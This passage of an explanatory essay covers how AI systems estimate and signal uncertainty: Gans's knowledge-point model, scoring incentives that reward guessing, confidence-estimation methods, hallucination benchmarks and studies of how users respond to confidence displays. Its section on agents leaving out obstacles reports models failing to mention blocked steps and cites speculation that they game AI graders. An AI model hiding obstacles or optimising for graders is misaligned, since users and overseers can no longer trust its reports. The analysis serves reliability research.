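In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the exact answer at certain randomly scattered knowledge points. Between two of these points the true answer wanders unpredictably, following the kind of random path that mathematicians call Brownian motion, and the AI's best guess is a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task at distance a from the knowledge point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

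ab/(a + b).

The error is zero at a knowledge point and greatest halfway between two. Over a gap of length X it averages X/6.

Using the AI for a task is worth 1 minus the ratio of expected squared error to q, and not using it is worth zero. The user breaks even when the expected squared error equals q, which is lower when the stakes are higher. A user who knows only the AI's average quality can't tell how close a task is to a knowledge point, so, like the analyst without a signal, this user has to apply one policy to every task.

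Judging the AI by its average gap is too optimistic. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight meters, where the longer spans sag more. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A walker who could tolerate an average of at most six meters would be wrong to rely on the figure of five. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

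When knowledge points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 2/λ divided by 6, and a user who sees only average quality should adopt the AI if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

A test that took one question from each gap would show only half the error that users experience. Improving the AI, which in this model means adding knowledge points, doesn't remove the difference. Doubling the number of points would shorten the bridge's spans to one and four meters, but 80% of the walk would still be on the longer ones.

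Now suppose the user can see each task's expected error and gives the AI only tasks with an expected error below q. Gans calls this "calibration", although the user benefits mainly from discrimination between tasks. The table compares the two kinds of user, using his formulas. Values are averages per task, and an answer with no error has a value of 1.

| User's tolerance for error (q) | Value of using the AI for every task | Value of choosing task by task | Share of tasks given to the AI |
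|---|---|---|---|
| Half the adoption threshold | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| At the threshold | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Twice the threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

In the first row, a user who sees only average quality should avoid the AI completely. A user who sees local reliability still benefits, because some tasks are always close to a knowledge point. In the last row, the AI is good enough to use for every task, and choosing task by task adds only 0.05.

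The signal is therefore most useful at the threshold, where using the AI for everything and not using it at all are equally good. Likewise, in the analyst's case, the strong highlights save the most time, 360 minutes, when a missed error wastes 70 minutes, the point at which checking everything and checking nothing take the same total time.

Real signals are less exact. Gans briefly considers a user who sees the expected error plus random noise, and who uses the AI when their best estimate of the error is below q. This user does almost as well as one who sees local reliability exactly when there is little noise, but hardly better than one who sees only average quality when there is a lot. Gans doesn't calculate how quickly the benefit shrinks as noise grows. In his model it never quite reaches zero, because an extreme enough reading will always change the user's decision. But a signal with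 only two levels, like the weak highlights, can provide no benefit.

Gans also considers workers who can pay to learn how reliable the AI is on each task. He finds this worthwhile if it costs less than the difference in payoff between choosing task by task and using the AI for everything, which is 1.18 in the first row of the table. But this comparison is right only for a worker who would otherwise have to use the AI. A worker who is free to do without it would get zero by doing so, and should therefore pay no more than 0.18, the payoff from choosing task by task.

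The model leaves out much of what makes checking hard. Its AI is never wrong at a knowledge point and always makes the best possible guess elsewhere, while a language model can be wrong about things it has seen many times. The model treats errors as a matter of degree, but a figure from the wrong column is simply wrong. In the basic version, the signal takes no effort to read and the user always responds to it correctly. Every task has the same stakes. Tasks lie on a line, although Gans argues that the inspection paradox also holds in more realistic spaces with many dimensions.

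The assumption most likely to affect the results is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. In practice, developers concentrate on the tasks people bring most often, and people learn to avoid tasks where AI has failed them. Both would place more tasks near knowledge points. The average user might then meet fewer errors than Gans's formula predicts, while someone with an unusual task might meet many more.

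## How AI systems estimate their own uncertainty, and how well

The user in Gans's model can see how reliable the AI is on each task. A real system has to estimate this, and the simplest way to report a low estimate would be to answer "I don't know." Language models do this less often than they could, partly because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

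Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares these tests to school exams, where an unsure student does better by guessing than by leaving a blank.

Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers on a 100-question test and has narrowed each of the other 40 down to four equally likely possibilities. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40. Guessing would get about ten of them right and raise the score to about 70, but the other 30 or so answers would be wrong and look no different from the correct ones.

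A penalty for errors removes this incentive. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* has a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has a probability s of being right, its expected score is

s(1 − τ) − (1 − s)τ = s − τ,

so answering is worthwhile only if s is greater than τ. With τ at 0.85, the 60 certain answers earn 9 points. The 40 guesses earn 1.5 points for the ten right answers and lose 25.5 for the 30 wrong ones. The model that guesses therefore ends with −15 points, and the one that abstains with 9.

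Some errors originate in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model will make certain errors at this stage even if the text contains none. They compare generating true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that gives every statement a probability can also do the sorting, by accepting statements whose probability is above a cutoff. The two error rates are then related by

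error rate in generating ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The exact version subtracts two terms. Both are small when plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match the text well.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday, for example, and each person has 364 plausible wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very poorly.

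Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the model would then lose points on most tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They think adding specialized hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known rankings still favor models that guess.

### Token probabilities

Even when a model doesn't admit doubt, there are ways to estimate it. The table lists the main ones.

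| Method | Extra computing per answer | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | Wording affects the score |
| Asking for a percentage | A few words | Nothing special | The percentage is often too high |
| Comparing several answers | Several more answers | Ability to repeat the question | Repeated errors look certain |
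| Classifier on internal activations | Very little | Access to the model's internals and graded examples | May fail on new kinds of question |
| Training the model to abstain | None after training | Ability to retrain the model | Users can't easily adjust its caution |

As a model writes, it already computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score an answer, software can multiply the probabilities of the chosen tokens or take the lowest one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying gives a score of 0.72.

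This score depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model might divide its probability evenly between "$2,977 million" and "$2.977 billion", so that each scores about 0.5, even though the amount itself has a probability near 1. Long answers also score lower than short ones when software multiplies the probabilities, because there are more numbers to multiply.

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well these probabilities match accuracy in six models. The average gap was about 17 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 22 points on APIGen, which tests whether models call software tools correctly.

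Calibration matters, but the analyst mainly needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confidence does this on three open models and three sets of factual questions, by withholding the lowest-confidence answers and counting how many were wrong. When token probabilities were used to measure confidence, an average of 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, so about two in five were right.

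### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a chatbot, with a few extra words, to state how sure it is as a percentage, but the model produces that percentage the same way it produces the answer, by choosing likely text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites research which found that these percentages are often too high, and that changing how the user asks for them helps on some tasks but not others.

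A more precise version shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Instead of using the model's reply, software compares the probabilities the model gave to the words "True" and "False". The researchers tested this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. They adjusted the scores using 500 graded answers and accepted only answers that scored above 65% in one test and 85% in another. Across the two tests, they accepted answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong.

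Models are worse at judging whether they can answer a question before they try it than after. Before Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to decide which math problems to attempt, it made the same choice almost every time. It scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 means correctly identifying every problem it could and couldn't solve. Predictions based on the lowest token probability in its answer, which is available only after an attempt, scored 0.76.

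### Comparing several answers

A model that hasn't learned a fact may give a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked a 2025 model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Semantic entropy turns this variation into a number. Software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that have the same meaning, and calculates

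H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five answers agree, H is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. "$2,977 million" and "$2.977 billion" belong to the same group, so a change of wording doesn't look like doubt.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 85% of the answers withheld because of high semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld based on token probabilities. On Yang and colleagues' math problems, however, semantic entropy with five answers scored 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer. A simpler count of how many of the five answers agreed scored 0.78. Math answers are usually single numbers, so grouping them by meaning may help little.

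Five answers take about five times as much computing as one, plus the work of comparing them. That is little computing for a single figure but a lot for an agent that works for an hour on each attempt. Some questions also have many good answers. If the analyst asks for one important risk facing a company, five different replies could all be right.

### Reading the model's internal state

While it writes, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which may contain information about errors that doesn't appear in the answer. Subramani and colleagues take the activations at one layer of the model, average them over the words of the answer, and train a small classifier to predict from the average whether the answer is right. The classifier needs graded answers to learn from, but once trained it requires very little computing.

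On MMLU this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 7. A standard statistical correction that used only the original token probabilities also reduced it to 7, so activations weren't necessary for better calibration.

They did help choose which answers to trust. Subramani and colleagues score each signal by the value of the decisions it leads to, as a share of the value a perfect signal would achieve. For high-stakes uses of the MMLU answers, the original token probabilities scored 0.54, the corrected ones 0.74 and the best classifier 0.80. On APIGen, averaged over all levels of risk, the scores were 0.53, 0.78 and 0.88. These scores look more impressive than they are, because a signal with no information can also score well. If half of a model's answers are right, a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.75 when averaged over all levels of risk.

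On summaries of scientific papers, the best classifier scored 0.78 and the corrected probabilities scored 0.77, so the activations added almost nothing. This was the task closest to the prose office workers have to check.

Only people with access to a model's internals can use this method, which excludes most customers of the leading AI companies. A classifier may also learn patterns that apply only to the questions it has seen. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a similar problem with a trained judge, a copy of Qwen3-14B modified by training on 8,000 graded trivia answers. On new questions from TriviaQA, the judge accepted 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. Both figures were better than those from asking the original model to judge the answers. The researchers also used the judge without further adjustment on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It still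 did better than the original model's own judgment, but the penalties for wrong answers outweighed the rewards for right ones, so never answering would have scored higher.

### Training a model to admit doubt

Developers can also train the model to state accurate confidence levels by rewarding a low Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Stating 100% gives 0.40, so exaggerating increases the expected penalty.

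Other methods reward abstention. TruthRL, which Zhang and colleagues tested, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The analyst needs 94.5%, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would still give many answers that the analyst should check.

In theory, changing the reward for abstaining should change how often a model answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that models retrained with different rewards answered almost the same share of questions. A confidence score is more flexible because each user can choose a threshold to suit the stakes.

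TruthRL did not make models much better at recognizing their errors either. Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same coverage and found that the original model would have got 84% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong, compared with 85% of those it declined when using semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage was that training also taught the models to answer more questions correctly.

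The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a classifier on the models' activations to withhold doubtful answers. At the same coverage, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, though the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy also often weakened the models' own confidence signals. Refitting the classifier after training mostly avoided this problem, but token probabilities could be less useful in a more accurate model.

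Some ways of training a model to judge which problems it can solve can make it worse at solving them. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate labels marking which math problems it could solve, it kept only about 13% of its ability to solve them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct judgments preserved that ability and raised the model's self-assessment score from 0.51 to 0.80. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also used reinforcement learning, on trivia questions with a small training budget, and found no consistent benefit.

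### How often current models guess

These experiments used small open models. For the leading commercial models, the best recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an AI agent writes the questions from reliable material, and people review them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

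wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined or gave a partial answer the rest of the time.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
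| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rates for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the other two rates come from the benchmark's own page.

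The hallucination rate doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. At maximum effort, Fable answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% incorrectly. That gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, meaning that when Fable didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer.

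A model can also have a low rate while answering very few questions correctly. One that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. If it got, say, 5% of the questions right, it would get 7.6% wrong (8% of the remaining 95%), and about 60% of its definite answers would be errors. About 13% of Fable's definite answers are errors.

A user needs both high accuracy and a low rate. A model with Fable's accuracy and Argon's rate would give 79 right answers and about one wrong one per 100 questions, and would decline or partly answer the other 20 or so. If it did as well on company reports, the analyst could accept its full answers unchecked and find the other figures by hand. But AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, and a model may behave differently when given a document that contains the answer.

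Developers can change the rate quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The benchmark's net score still rewards some guessing. A right answer adds as much as a wrong one subtracts, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The same is true of TruthRL.

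### Long answers

A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer. Suppose each statement in the manager's 12-statement summary is 95% likely to be right, and errors are independent. The chance that all 12 are right is then 0.95¹², or about 54%. A manager who sees "54%" beside the summary knows that it may well contain an error, but needs a separate estimate for each statement to know where to look.

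One way to estimate uncertainty about each statement in a summary is to generate the whole summary several times and see which statements recur. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes an earlier method, SelfCheckGPT, that works this way without consulting any outside source. A statement may be missing from the other versions because it is false or because the emphasis differed. Software could instead turn each statement into a question and ask it five times, but 12 statements would then require 60 more answers.

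Another approach compares each part of a claim with evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model split a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. For example, the claim that a drug reduces strokes in older patients might require that the patients were old enough and that strokes became less common. A smaller model then estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. For each condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support.

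Abdaljalil and colleagues tried this with six language models on two scientific benchmarks, SciFact and PubMedQA. The models differed little in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence results substantially reduced every model's error rate.

The method uses the largest score for any single condition, ignoring its sign, as its overall confidence, so a well-supported condition can hide one with no support. Suppose the evidence clearly shows that the patients were old enough (a score of 0.95) but contains almost nothing about strokes (0.02). Under the rules for PubMedQA, the system answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95. Taking the lowest score would be safer, though the system would then withhold more answers.

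None of these methods can flag an omission.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a threshold on any confidence score, with a statistical guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for abstention. The developer collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, and tries a series of thresholds. For each threshold, the developer counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. The developer then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target error rate.

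If the target is the analyst's break-even rate of 5.5%, the developer needs 54 accepted answers with no errors, the same number the analyst needed with random checks, or 114 with two errors. But the developer does this testing only once, and many users can share the resulting threshold.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate on questions like those in the sample. It doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is right, and it doesn't cover each type of question separately. Suppose three quarters of the accepted figures are simple extractions, all correct, and a quarter are reconciliations, of which 20% are wrong. The average error rate is 5%, which meets the target, but someone who uses the tool only for reconciliations will face an error rate of 20%. If reconciliations later make up half of the accepted figures, the average doubles to 10%.

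Salem and colleagues found that under a fairly mild change in the mix of questions, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for different subjects and difficulty levels. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, two of the three small models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro exam, one of these two models answered no questions, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit for some groups.

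Separate guarantees also need more data. To show with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is below 10%, a developer needs at least 29 accepted answers with no errors. To show this for five groups at once with the same confidence, the developer needs at least 44 for each group. Rare types of question may never reach that number, and a new type has no graded answers.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

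An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and writing up the results. Sometimes it finds direct evidence that the result will be incomplete, such as a missing file, and only has to tell the user. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI tested whether its models do this. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

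Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of the firm's coding tests because it was more likely to omit key facts from its answers.

Better estimates of uncertainty may not help here. Suppose the analyst's agent can't open one of the ten reports, so it takes that company's figures from the previous year's report and doesn't mention the substitution. It has copied all ten figures correctly from the wrong document, so it might give the same figures with high confidence if asked again. But the record of its steps includes the failed attempt to open the file, and ordinary software could use that record to mark all ten rows without estimating any probabilities.

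Training might encourage these omissions for the same reason that it encourages guessing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If graders give higher scores to reports that look complete, a model could score better by not mentioning that a file was missing. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's test results don't establish the cause.

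### Errors that a model repeats

Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated answers all measure how undecided a model is, so they are best at detecting errors that come from guessing. If a model misreads a table in the same way every time, the wrong figure may have a high token probability, the model may state high confidence in it, and five attempts may all agree.

Suppose the analyst's software flags a figure whenever five attempts don't all agree. If the model gives a particular wrong figure half of the time, there is only a 3% chance that all five attempts will repeat it. If it gives that figure 90% of the time, the chance is 59%, and at 98% it is 90%. More attempts would help catch an error the model makes half of the time, but would hardly help with one it makes 98% of the time.

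In a 2025 example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three. The correct answer is one, so even the most common answer was wrong. Models can also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text. A second model may share the same misconception, or may follow the same faulty rule, as the four systems did when they overlooked debt-covenant thresholds.

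Methods that learn from graded answers have a better chance of catching repeated errors. A classifier may learn that figures from tables with several columns are often wrong, even when the model is confident about them. Conformal methods also count repeated errors, because they compare the model's answers with known correct ones. But they can only raise the confidence threshold, and if the wrong answers have the highest confidence, no threshold will meet the target and the system will have to decline everything.

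Whether a signal saves the analyst time can depend on how many errors the model repeats. Suppose the model repeats six of the ten wrong figures on every attempt, while the other four vary. Comparing answers across attempts flags those four, along with 16 correct figures that also varied. These flags are exactly as informative as the weak highlights, so the analyst still has to check all 100 figures.

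## Whether people check the right answers when shown confidence

In the calculations so far, the analyst has used each signal in the best possible way. Real users may ignore a signal, misread it or trust it too much.

Suppose the analyst would normally check 60 of the 100 figures, but a confidence score leads them to check only 30. That saves three hours. Their checking has become more selective if they now skip a larger share of the right figures than of the wrong ones, but if the shares are equal, they are only checking less. The final table improves only if the checks reveal more errors and the analyst can correct them. Less checking, more selective checking and better final answers are separate outcomes, and many studies measure only one.

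### An experiment with three displays

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured all three. They gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, and half of the answers were wrong. Before giving their own answer, participants could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web, and software recorded what they did.

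Everyone saw the same text, but each of the four groups of 48 people saw different information about its uncertainty. One group saw none. Another saw a bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

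| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Searched the web on right answers | Searched the web on wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 27% | 33% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22% | 33% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 16% | 34% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 35% | 37% | 65% |

These are estimates from statistical models, and the paper gives slightly different values in different places.

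Showing people a confidence percentage for each step made them check less. They searched the web on 25% of answers and clicked links on 32%, compared with 34% and 56% for the group with no confidence display. One participant who saw the percentages didn't verify anything because the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information.

The searches they did make were more selective, covering 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. People who saw a score for the whole answer also reported searching more often when the answer was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). But the group with no display reported a similar difference (57% against 48%), though it was not statistically significant. The score may have contributed little to the difference.

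People in all four groups searched on about a third of the wrong answers. The step-level display seems to have reduced searches on right answers without increasing searches on wrong ones. That saves effort, but it gives no reason to expect better final answers, and no display reliably improved them.

If the analyst checked figures as selectively as the step-level group searched, and ten of 100 figures were wrong, the analyst would check about three of the wrong ones and 14 of the right ones. About 19% of the checked figures would be wrong, compared with 8% of the unchecked ones. These error rates are almost the same as the 20% and 7.5% with the weak highlights. The unchecked figures would still be wrong often enough to be worth checking.

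Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy canceled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have risen by almost five points, and the shading would have looked successful by that measure even though people would have caught fewer errors.

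Checking also often failed. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Villavicencio and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions may have limited how much checking helped.

The researchers tested realistic confidence signals, without selecting answers for which the model's uncertainty was informative or correcting its percentages for overconfidence. The displays also differed in how the uncertainty was calculated, so the results may not be due to the level of detail alone. With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

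### What readers infer from ordinary prose

Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. People read each model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the readers couldn't see. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

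The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the analyst's weak highlights. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognizing errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure."

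Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether wording could convey a model's confidence. They had the models write "not sure," "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions of each explanation, and showed people one version regardless of the model's actual confidence. They analyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

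The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most people lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. People who can look up the correct answer may benefit more from knowing that the model's answer is doubtful.

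### Words and percentages

Verbal hedges are easy to read but imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question when different phrases introduced it. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's," and 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's." Few writers would expect "sure" and "confident" to differ so much. The analyst also couldn't use any of these phrases to decide whether a figure is at least 94.5% likely to be right, the threshold for accepting it unchecked.

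A percentage is more precise, but people disagree about what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

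For that user, even a perfectly calibrated figure of 85% could be harmful, because they would take it as a reason not to check.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine. Some screenshots had no indicator, and some showed only sources. The others showed high or low confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by sources. The researchers assigned confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. For example, some people saw a high-confidence marking on a wrong answer that advised watering a snake plant every day.

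People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62, both above the middle of the scale. The small difference between them was similar for right and wrong answers, and the format made no significant difference. Right answers scored only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so the arbitrary confidence label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

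Participants rated a single screenshot, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have checked the answer. Someone with a sick plant might take a low-confidence warning more seriously. But the results give little reason to expect a label alone to lead people to check the right answers.

### Hedges placed at random

An older experiment seems more encouraging. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" on half. The third group saw the answers without hedges, and the fourth saw no AI answers.

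People answered correctly 64% of the time when the AI's answers had no hedges, 68% when they had impersonal hedges, and 73% when they had first-person ones. Accuracy with impersonal hedges was not significantly higher than without hedges. The group without AI had the highest accuracy, at 74%.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges improved accuracy by making people more doubtful in general, which is useful when half of an AI's answers are wrong, rather than by showing them where the errors were.

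People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of people who gave the correct answer from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 92% to 89%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising the share from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right.

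With a more accurate AI, the same reactions could do more harm than good. If only 10% of answers were wrong, adding a random first-person hedge would lower people's accuracy by about two percentage points, and an impersonal one by about nine. These are rough projections from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to an AI they knew to be reliable. But they show that a hedge can make people check more without helping them choose what to check.

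Two years later, Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar design with scores that came from the model itself. Those scores could have contained information about errors, yet accuracy didn't improve. Their participants were already skeptical, and many said they checked answers because they knew AI makes mistakes. Their skepticism left less room for a display to improve results by adding doubt.

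### Highlights in translation

Translators and programmers who work with AI often have to edit its output, so experiments can measure whether highlights save them time. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of English social media posts and medical research summaries. Each language had four groups of three translators. One group worked without highlights, and the other three each saw a different kind.

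One kind of highlight came from a model trained to find translation errors. Another marked words where the translation model's output had high uncertainty. The third marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which is about as good as highlights could be in practice.

None of the highlights consistently made translators faster. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on medical texts than they later were without them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts prompted slow checks of terminology, while those in social media posts marked style issues that were quick to fix.

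Even the best highlights save little time if people still read everything. Translators made between 47% and 79% of their edits outside the highlighted text, depending on the language and the kind of highlight. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights had missed errors, so the highlights became something extra to look at.

The highlights did help translators correct serious mistakes. The researchers had planted 13, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, and the highlights covered most of them. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. Yet most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which may explain why even the best highlights were unpopular.

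For the analyst, this would be like checking every figure but missing fewer errors. That could matter more than saving time when a missed error has serious consequences.

### Highlights in code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer did three tasks with a ten-minute limit. One task had no highlights, one had highlights on pieces of code to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on the pieces that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code.

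| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Changed by earlier programmers | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with those based on low probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

Highlights on low-probability code often marked places where Codex had several good options, such as the name of a new variable, and missed obvious errors. One programmer said there were so many highlights that they were "noise, so I completely ignored it." People changed the marked code 26% of the time, compared with 23% for the same code without highlights. With highlights based on earlier edits, the share rose from about 47% to 65%.

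People responded to highlights that marked likely errors, but those highlights could be made only because other programmers had already corrected the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on records of how programmers edit AI code, which might produce similar highlights for new code. Their experiment doesn't show how good those highlights would be.

### When unmarked text looks safe

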